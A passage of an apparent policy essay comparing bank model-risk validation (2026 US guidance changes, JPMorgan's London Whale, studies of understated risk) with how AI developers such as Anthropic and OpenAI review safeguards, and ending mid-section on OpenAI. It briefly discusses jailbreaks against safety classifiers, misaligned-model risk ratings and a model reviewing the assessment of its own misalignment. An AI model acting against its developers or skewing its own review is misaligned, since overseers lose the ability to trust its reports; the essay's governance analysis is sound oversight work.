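Validation should still generally come before a model's first use. The 2011 guidance made an exception where missing data or other limitations made this infeasible. The new guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of an exception, and says the bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This exception seems riskier, because a product team with a launch date can nearly always point to an urgent business need.

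The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose controls for them under their general risk management, while other kinds of AI model remain covered. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, adds that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, the guidance covers neither a bank's own chatbot nor the company that developed the model behind it.

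### The case for and against the change

The main argument for the change is that examiners had turned advice into rules. The law firm Davis Polk says they long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and that many people found it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Orrick, another law firm, reports that the guidance led to heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and that industry feedback and recent OCC comments suggested it was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. Both firms advise banks. A bank under this kind of pressure learns to set up a separate department and produce extensive documentation, neither of which proves that anyone examined the model carefully. A small bank may have only one person who understands its model, and changing who that person reports to wouldn't give the bank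 a second opinion.

The argument against the change is that structure is much easier to check than rigour. An examiner can establish who the validators report to in an afternoon, but has to repeat some of their work to judge its rigour. Validators also lose leverage. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to hold back a profitable model could warn the head of lending that examiners would ask about it. The remaining power to act against unsafe practices is a poor substitute, because it may apply only once the practices are already unsafe.

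The change is easier to defend for organisational structure than for pay. The 2011 guidance already treated separation as a means to an end, so the new text mostly shifts the emphasis. But if quality depends on rigour, it matters a great deal whether a bank rewards validators for being rigorous, and the new guidance gives no advice on that. The practical loss may be smaller for models that determine a bank's capital. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that American capital rules had their own validation requirements, and those rules are not among the documents the OCC rescinded.

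British supervisors have kept more of the structure. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital from their own models. The authority expects these banks to give validators a separate reporting line from developers and model owners, and access to the board or its committees. Validators should have no stake in whether a model is approved, and the authority suggests separate incentives as one way to keep them impartial. Internal audit should verify that validators have the standing and incentives to be critical. The bank must make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework. The principles apply regardless of technology, so they contain no general exclusion for generative AI.

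The Prudential Regulation Authority amended its policy in April 2026. Its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that the expectations in SS1/23 are not conditions for approval of banks' internal models. But from 16 April, the authority also expected these banks to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23, according to its *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026). The American agencies withdrew their 2011 guidance the next day.

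| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Generally no role in development or use, and no stake in the result | "Sufficient independence"; no particular structure | No role in development, no stake in approval, separate reporting lines |
| Validators' pay | Can be tied to the quality of validation | Not discussed | Separate incentives suggested |
| Standing | Explicit authority to challenge and escalate | Enough to bring about change | Enough to challenge, with access to the board |
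| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No general exclusion |
| Force | Guidance that examiners treated as binding | No criticism for non-compliance | Supervisory expectation, but not a condition of model approval |

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. The office's London positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the person behind them the London Whale. The 2011 guidance had been in place for nine months when the trouble started.

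In January 2012 the CIO was over its VaR limit and had pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior management had also told the office to reduce the capital its positions required. The bank's own Management Task Force, which reported in January 2013, found that people in the CIO thought the existing VaR model was too conservative. A trader there had told a mathematician to build a new one. The mathematician reported to that trader, had never built a VaR model before, and had asked for more support than he got.

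The new model went to JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which the bank called "independent" in its *CIO Task Force Update* of July 2012. According to the magazine *CFO*, the group noticed that staff ran the calculations on spreadsheets and found this process "error prone". But it required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past forecasts with actual results. The task force found that the CIO had pressed the group to hurry, and saw some evidence that the group did so. The group approved the model at the end of January, and the CIO promised to automate the calculations but never did.

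Approval of the new model halved the CIO's reported VaR, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Management had temporarily raised the limit for the whole bank because it expected the new model to lower VaR, according to the *CIO Task Force Update*. This put the reviewers in a difficult position, because rejecting the model could have left the bank over its normal limit with no easy way to get back under it. Over the first quarter, the face value of the CIO's credit derivatives grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

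The spreadsheets did contain an error. One step should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2 to 3, this gave 20% instead of 40%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility the model measured and so lowered the VaR. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

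Better validation might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the bank tolerated most of them. A correct VaR would have kept one more limit in breach, and somebody would still have had to respond. But this breach had already required a decision from the bank's top management, and the new model ended it while the positions were growing.

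Both sides of the argument about the 2026 guidance can cite this case. The Model Review Group was separate from the traders and had to approve the model, but its review was still not rigorous. On the other hand, the mathematician worked for a trader who wanted a lower number, and the CFO reported that some of the CIO's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office. The bank's supervisor, the OCC, also missed the problem. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had told the OCC about the breach and the coming model, and that the OCC had not questioned either at the time.

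The bank's remedies covered the chief risk officer's standing and employees' pay as well as the models. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, lists recommendations from a board committee, all of which the full board approved. Under them, the bank would need the board risk committee's agreement to hire or fire the chief risk officer, and would consult it on that officer's pay. The risk committee would also get more systematic reports on model approvals. The bank recovered as much pay as it could from those most directly involved, and cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million.

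### How often banks' own models understate risk

JPMorgan's case can't show how common the problem is. Three studies of bank data give a better idea.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines German banks after 2007, when regulators began letting them set capital from their own models. Banks moved loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans still under fixed rules. An earlier version of the paper reported that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the example of $1 billion of loans, half a point was enough to cut capital by a quarter.

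Some of this error may have been honest, because the period includes the financial crisis and a model built on good years will underpredict defaults in a bad one. But that doesn't easily explain why banks that stood to gain more from underreporting did more of it, or why banks charged higher interest on loans that their models rated as safer. The higher rates suggest that the people setting prices knew about the risk. As with the Boeing representatives who knew about the slow simulator response, people inside the banks had information that didn't reach the regulator.

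Because nobody knows a borrower's true risk, Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), compared different American banks' estimates of the chance that the same borrower would default on a large loan they shared. The estimates should be roughly equal, but banks with less capital gave lower ones. In a 2014 version of the paper, the differences were as large as 1 percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's main capital ratio by up to a third.

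*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often trading losses at large banks exceeded the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates between 2002 and 2012. If a bank's VaR is accurate at the one-in-a-hundred level, its losses should exceed it on about 0.6 days per quarter. The models were less reliable when banks had less capital to absorb a mistake. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its VaR about 1.3 more times in the next quarter, roughly twice the sample average.

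None of these studies compared banks that had strong validators with banks that had weak ones, so they can't show how much understatement validation prevented. They do show that a lot of understatement passed validation. The German banks' models needed their supervisor's approval as well as internal validation, and the bias remained after both.

The best evidence that stronger internal control helps comes from Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored more than seventy large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk (exposure to rare, very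 large losses), fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

A cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the risk officer would deserve less of the credit. The researchers controlled for many differences between banks, but couldn't assign strong risk officers at random, the way the Gujarat trial assigned auditors. The score also covers the whole risk function, not just model validation. Still, the result fits the 2011 guidance's emphasis on influence, and it is a reason to compare reviewers' rank and pay with those of the people they have to challenge.

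### How far the comparison with AI safeguards goes

L4 is closer to a bank's trading positions than to its VaR model, even though L4 and the VaR model are both called models, because L4 is the product. The VaR model corresponds to the tests behind Larkfield's claim that its classifier stops 97% of attacks. Both produce a reassuring number, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe it and whether it is the right number to rely on.

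The biggest difference is that banks can compare many of their forecasts with what happened. A VaR model produces a forecast every trading day. Under the Basel rules of the period that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank multiplied its VaR by at least 3 to calculate its capital for market risk. If losses exceeded VaR on five days in a year of 250 trading days, the multiplier rose to 3.4, and at ten days it reached 4. An accurate model would have five or more such days in about 11% of years. A model whose VaR was exceeded twice as often as it should be would have five or more in about 56% of years, so the test would miss it in nearly half of all years, even with 250 forecasts a year.

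An AI developer is far less able than a bank to check its risk estimates against outcomes when the harm is severe. Suppose Larkfield puts the chance of a catastrophe from L4 at 0.1% a year, but it's really 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if Larkfield were right and 90% if it were wrong, so ten such years would be almost no evidence that its estimate was right. At 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe. A bank always finds out when a borrower stops paying, but successful misuse of L4 can go unnoticed because somebody who gets dangerous instructions from it has a strong reason to hide that.

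Developers can test the smaller forecasts that go into a safeguards report. Larkfield could predict how many working jailbreaks outsiders will find in L4's first month, or what share of banned users will get back in, and then compare the predictions with the results. Similarly, bank validators check the default rates that go into the capital formula, because no bank can directly check whether the formula meets its aim of covering losses expected once in a thousand years. AI developers have the data for this kind of back-testing. It can expose a team whose estimates are consistently too optimistic, but it can't show that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

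Banks also answer to a supervisor, whose examiners can ask for the validation file. A bank needs permission before it can use its own model to set its capital. AI developers have no equivalent oversight. Laws in California and the European Union require some of them to document how they manage severe risks, but neither requires an official to approve the safeguards before a release. Given what happened at JPMorgan and in Germany, a supervisor would be no guarantee. But a safeguard reviewer who is overruled inside an AI company has fewer people to turn to than a bank validator does.

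Validation is an established profession in banking. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected validators to combine technical skill with knowledge of the business that uses the model, and large banks employ departments of such people. A validator who falls out with a trading desk can look for the same job at another bank. AI developers have skilled people who test safeguards, but the field is young, its methods are still changing, and there is no agreed standard for how many hours of failed attacks are enough to call a classifier safe. Few companies offer this work on the most capable models, so falling out with an employer is a greater risk to a tester's career.

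Another advantage of banks is that the bank as a whole ultimately bears its model risk, which the Federal Reserve and OCC partly relied on to justify validation. A chief executive therefore has a selfish reason to want honest validators, even if the trading desk doesn't. That reason is weaker at banks that expect a government rescue, and weaker still at Larkfield, where most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. A bank that doubts its model can also hold extra capital to pay for financial losses, but capital can't undo a death. The closest equivalent for Larkfield would be to leave a margin, for example by giving fewer people access to L4 than its test results seem to allow.

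AI safeguards also go out of date faster than bank models. Attackers put much more effort into finding inputs that make classifiers fail than borrowers put into defeating credit models, and one attacker can publish a method that thousands of others copy. The annual review that the 2011 guidance set as a minimum would be much too slow for AI safeguards.

Many of a bank's internal arrangements don't depend on any of these advantages. A developer could give its safeguards reviewers a separate reporting line, have them run their own tests, leave any decision to fire the head of the review team to the board, and keep a record of the releases that changed because of the reviewers' findings. It could also approve a model with conditions, as banks do, though JPMorgan's experience shows that missing a condition must have a consequence. If Larkfield's committee approves L4 on the promise of a second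 classifier by 1 June, the approval should lapse on 1 June unless the classifier is running.

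## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaves the final judgment on its safeguards to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management, oversee them but normally hear of a decision only after the two have made it.

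### From draft to approval

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report combines what Larkfield put into its capabilities report and its safeguards report, but it covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that the company uses only internally. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

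Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders as well. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

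Sending the comments to the board makes it harder for the chief executive to suppress an objection. But it falls short of managerial independence in IEEE's sense, because the criticism reaches the board through the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who have just decided whether to accept it.

The policy also sets no maximum acceptable risk. Anthropic lists standards it would like the whole industry to meet, such as a strong argument that a model won't make its users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet them unconditionally. The chief executive and the RSO therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and their own tolerance for risk affects the result.

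### When rivals pose the same risk

The procedure changes if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by what its competitors are doing. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. If any one company withdrew its model, the novice would use another, so each company can truthfully call its own marginal risk close to zero, even though the five together are responsible for the whole risk.

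Anthropic may use this kind of argument, but it has to do more to justify it. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and the argument is part of the case, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals in the Risk Report. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report, and this is the only point in the procedure where the trust can refuse.

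The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report that contains the argument, so they probably decide first whether to give up some of their authority. They can approve the report by themselves if the experts rate the overall risk low. If the experts rate it high, the company has to hold back, find a justification that doesn't rely heavily on its rivals, or persuade the board and the trust.

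There's no sign that Anthropic has understated its risk ratings for this reason, and it recently raised one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the rating for risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The new rating was "low", so the exception still didn't apply.

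### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Until February 2026, Anthropic judged safeguards one model at a time. Its 2024 and 2025 policies set capability thresholds and matched them to packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Staff wrote a Capability Report on whether a model was near a threshold. If the model needed the next package, they also wrote a Safeguards Report on whether that package was in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided on both reports.

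Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* permitted release if Anthropic found that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds that the existing ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate. It also permitted release of a model found to have passed a threshold, provided that Anthropic had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and then assessed the model's capabilities again.

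Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

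In October 2024, Anthropic had described its plans for the protections against misuse. It would vary access by who the user was, screen prompts and answers with classifiers in real time, run slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. ASL-3 also required better security against theft of the model's weights.

The old rule did part of what an independent reviewer might otherwise have had to do. It put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the stronger ones. A reviewer who wanted to avoid the extra work would have had to make a positive case that Opus 4 was safe without it. Outsiders could also see which set of safeguards applied to each model, although they still depended on Anthropic to judge whether those safeguards worked.

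The weakness was that Anthropic could change the standard. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. The change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. Its other reason was that few employees could steal the weights.

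That reasoning may well be right, but the company lowered its own target about a week before having to meet it. An outside reviewer might have agreed to the change, but would not have been preparing for a launch.

Two other checks have weakened. Under the first version of the policy, in 2023, the board approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because its best tests changed too often. Version 2.2 required the chief executive and the RSO to inform the board and the trust of a decision to deploy before going ahead. Version 3.4 only requires them to do so promptly after approving a Risk Report.

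### Releases between reports

Writing reports on a schedule rather than for a launch clearly helps independence, because no product team is waiting for the writers and critics to finish. Anthropic had already learned that frequent deadlines could harm the work. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because teams were putting frequency ahead of thoroughness.

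The disadvantage is that a particular release may get less scrutiny. A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. A model launched just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore be on sale for about seven months before a full Risk Report covers it.

Anthropic releases each new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. It must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. But the policy requires internal criticism, joint approval and notice to the board only for Risk Reports. For a launch between reports, the only approval requirement in the policy is the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The chief executive and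 the RSO may also have already decided on the launch, since they decide on deployment plans when they approve a report.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered a striking advance on its earlier models, was an immediate test of the new system. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. It replaced its policy on the same day, as *joanv's Shortform* pointed out on an AI safety forum, and also published its first Risk Report. The system card for Mythos Preview followed on 7 April, 42 days later.

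*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, another forum post, argues that this was too late. For some internal deployments, the version of the policy then in force required Anthropic to publish a risk discussion within 30 days. The post also argues that Anthropic had let a small group of outside customers use the model early, which might count as a public deployment and require immediate publication. The dispute is over what "deployment" means and whether Mythos met the conditions, and the policy makes the RSO responsible for interpreting it.

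Anthropic revised the rule in May. For internal models, the 30 days now start when Anthropic determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so a slower determination would give the company more time to publish.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before allowing wider use of Mythos as an agent within the company. Anthropic later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour had appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. A day is enough to rerun existing tests, but not to design new ones or watch the model carry out multi-day tasks.

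### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and approves development and deployment decisions under it. The officer also reviews major contracts, handles reports that the company has broken the policy, and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources.

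These duties give one person a lot of control over the standard as well as the decision. If it's unclear whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, the RSO can interpret the phrase and, if the result is awkward, propose clearer wording. The board has to approve any change in consultation with the LTBT, but Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026, and three of them altered a danger threshold or clarified how to apply it. An employee who thinks the RSO has misread the policy can complain to someone else, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the RSO's conduct.

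Both known holders of the post have been co-founders with senior technical jobs. Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a technology news site. Version 3.4 describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", so it's unclear whether Kaplan still held the post in December 2026.

Someone who leads a company's science is likely to have helped shape the models under review, and perhaps the methods for testing them, so the RSO faces a self-review problem. The financial stakes are also large. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, worth around $14 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The company then went public in November, generating enormous fortunes for its founders and early employees, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez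 (2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

If a delayed launch took 1% off the share price, a holder with $14 billion would lose $140 million on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, though Kanchwala notes in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* that the pledges aren't binding. Even a founder who cared only about the 20% they planned to keep would lose $28 million.

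A co-founder also has advantages as a reviewer. They understand the technology, don't depend on the job for an income, and would be hard for the chief executive to dismiss or ignore. A co-founder with the same shareholding as the chief executive would also score well on the measures of rank and relative pay that Ellul and Yerramilli used for banks' risk officers. A salaried compliance officer with no shares would have less reason to favour a launch but might be easier to overrule.

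Both the chief executive and the RSO have to approve a Risk Report, so the RSO can presumably refuse. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. It also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO, whereas JPMorgan, after its London Whale losses, gave its board's risk committee a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer.

A second signature protects less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. If each would wrongly approve an inadequate report 20% of the time, the chance that both approve it ranges from 4%, if their errors are independent, to 20%, if their errors are identical. Two co-founders who read the same draft and have similar financial stakes in the company are probably closer to the higher figure than two strangers would be.

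### The internal critics and the 200 readers

The colleagues who comment on a Risk Report have less at stake than the RSO, although many of them probably own shares. They cannot stop a release, so their influence depends on whether the chief executive and the RSO find their comments persuasive, or fear that the board will.

| | RSO | Internal critics |
|---|---|---|
| Did they do their own analysis? | Not required; the RSO judges a report that staff have drafted | Not required; they comment on the draft |
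| Whom do they answer to? | Not specified; shares the decision with the chief executive | Anthropic's management |
| Who pays them? | Anthropic; both known holders are co-founders with very large shareholdings | Anthropic, with many probably holding shares |
| Can they stop a release? | Apparently, by refusing approval, but there is no rule for a disagreement | No |

The policy doesn't specify who chooses the critics or how long they have. It also doesn't entitle them to see raw test results or run their own tests. A critic who sees only the draft can spot a weak argument, but is unlikely to discover that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the most favourable one.

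For the August 2026 report, Anthropic used one of its own models, Mythos 5, as one of the critics of the section on misalignment, and gave it unusually broad access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model can read far more of a company's records than a human critic can. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model's review raised one of the same concerns as his own. But Mythos 5 was also one of the main models whose possible misalignment the section assessed. If it had been misaligned in the way the report was meant to rule out, its review would have been worth very little.

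After approval, Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. These readers act as a check on the public version because they know what the company has removed and can object if the cuts mislead outsiders. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance got the complete report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information relevant to the risks was too sensitive to spread through a growing company. With 200 readers, Anthropic still could not count on keeping a serious disagreement secret, but the policy lets management choose who they are. Choosing some of them at random would make the check harder to weaken.

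### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of the arrangement most independent of Anthropic's profits. The company designed it in 2023 to help hold the business to its public mission while letting investors make money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust supplements Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests.

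The trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares, describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust appoints its own new members. Anthropic announced one of the latest, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, in 2026.

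The trust has less power over safeguards than over the board. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of external reviewers. They cannot veto an ordinary release, and the company only has to consult them when it changes the policy. If they thought that the chief executive and the RSO were approving inadequate safeguards, their strongest remedy would be to replace directors, and the board could then replace the chief executive. That might take months, and trustees would hesitate to do it over a single disputed classifier.

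By the time of the August 2026 report, the trustees had not requested an external review, and Mowshowitz thought they should request one next time. METR, an outside evaluation group, did publish a review of one section in October.

Directors chosen by the trust also still owe duties to stockholders, as Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel explains in an article quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The article concluded that they probably couldn't take a step as drastic as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023.

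The trust isn't secure against Anthropic's founders either. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Other employees have a separate class of shares with a vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

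Trustees who may later work for Anthropic also aren't quite as disinterested as their lack of shares implies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, served as a trustee before becoming an Anthropic executive in August 2026. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his judgment, but a compulsory gap of a few years between the two roles would remove most of the doubt about trustees' independence.

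### The yearly compliance check

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check. In functional safety terms, the check is an audit rather than an assessment.

An auditor of this kind could find that a Risk Report was late, that nobody had asked for internal comments, or that only 150 employees had received the complete version. Anthropic chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did with theirs, but dates and distribution lists are harder to interpret in a biased way than most test results.

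A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August shows the limits of such a check. For almost a year, the classifiers that screen for biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors, because the traffic was labeled as internal use. According to Mowshowitz, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The gap probably existed when the chief executive and the RSO approved the February Risk Report. But the policy requires Anthropic either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy deviations, so Anthropic arguably complied once it reported the gap.

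The same difficulty separating procedure from substance arose in Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy. In 2024 the company admitted to four shortfalls. Two of the four were that it finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The delay was trivial, but weak tests could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it had no independent reviewer to confirm this.

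### Self-certification and Anthropic's reasons for it

Critics see all this as Anthropic certifying itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, judges that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz says of the August report's conclusion that Anthropic's continued AI development does more good than harm: "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless to them, and thinks the bar for rewriting it should be much higher.

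The objection is stronger under the new policy than under the old one. In 2025, the chief executive and the RSO had to decide whether a model needed a particular package of safeguards and whether that package was in place. Now they also weigh risks against benefits to the world, with no fixed limit. Because this question is broader, two people with billions of dollars in shares can more easily reach a convenient answer in good faith.

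Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. If one developer stops to build better safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses influence and the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic has therefore promised to hold back unilaterally only in certain cases, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

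This explains why a company might refuse to commit to an absolute standard of safety, but not why people with a stake in the launch should judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A reviewer with no shares could take rivals' models into account just as well, and would have less reason to exaggerate how careless they are.

Anthropic's reason for keeping the judgment in-house is more practical. It notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing Risk Reports from outside, and it calls its own use of external reviewers an experiment. In principle it agrees with much of the criticism, and its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded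 in AI companies.

Anthropic's conduct gives some reason to trust it in the meantime. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but came to value them because the company disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. His view was only moderately favourable, and he was assuming that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A large shareholding evidently doesn't prevent a chief executive from stopping releases. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the RSO would ordinarily decide whether to resume them.

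## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee

At OpenAI, one person can approve a release, whereas Anthropic requires two people to approve a Risk Report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or anyone he designates makes the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of the company's own safety leaders. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees the process and can halt a release, though there is no public record of it ever doing so.

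### What the advisory group decides

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which Larkfield followed for L4, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the safeguards report and then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient.

By that point the group has already settled other questions that narrow its choice. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to mass harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A release needs a new review only if the model could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses, and OpenAI expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards. If Larkfield's committee decided that L4's report also covered a slightly better successor, nobody would have to reconsider whether 95% was a sensible target for the classifier.

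OpenAI is stricter about measuring danger than about measuring safeguards. It sets the warning score for its automated capability tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis later. If a model scores below that score, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed. If the model scores above it, the group can recommend safeguards or order a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

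OpenAI staff set a separate target for each safeguard, so there is no common pass mark. The company used to rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, but dropped this approach in 2025 as flawed. A model that refuses every question on a bioweapons test scores zero, even if an attacker could get answers by rephrasing the questions. Testing each safeguard separately gives better evidence, but the Safety Advisory Group then has more to judge without a fixed number as a standard.

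The rule that the group should keep its requests "targeted and non-disruptive" is reasonable when two remedies work equally well. For example, restricting a model to vetted users for a month may reduce the risk as much as delaying it for everyone. But reviewers rarely know that two remedies are equally good. The rule also emphasizes the cost of needless delay (D in the earlier formula), which reviewers seldom overlook when their employer bears it.

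OpenAI also lets itself adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, since Anthropic doesn't promise to stay more protective than its rivals. But Anthropic's board and trust must approve when an argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, while OpenAI's framework requires no extra approval.

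### Appointment, reappointment and the "filibuster"

The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and names the chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the chair could recommend release even if most members disagreed.

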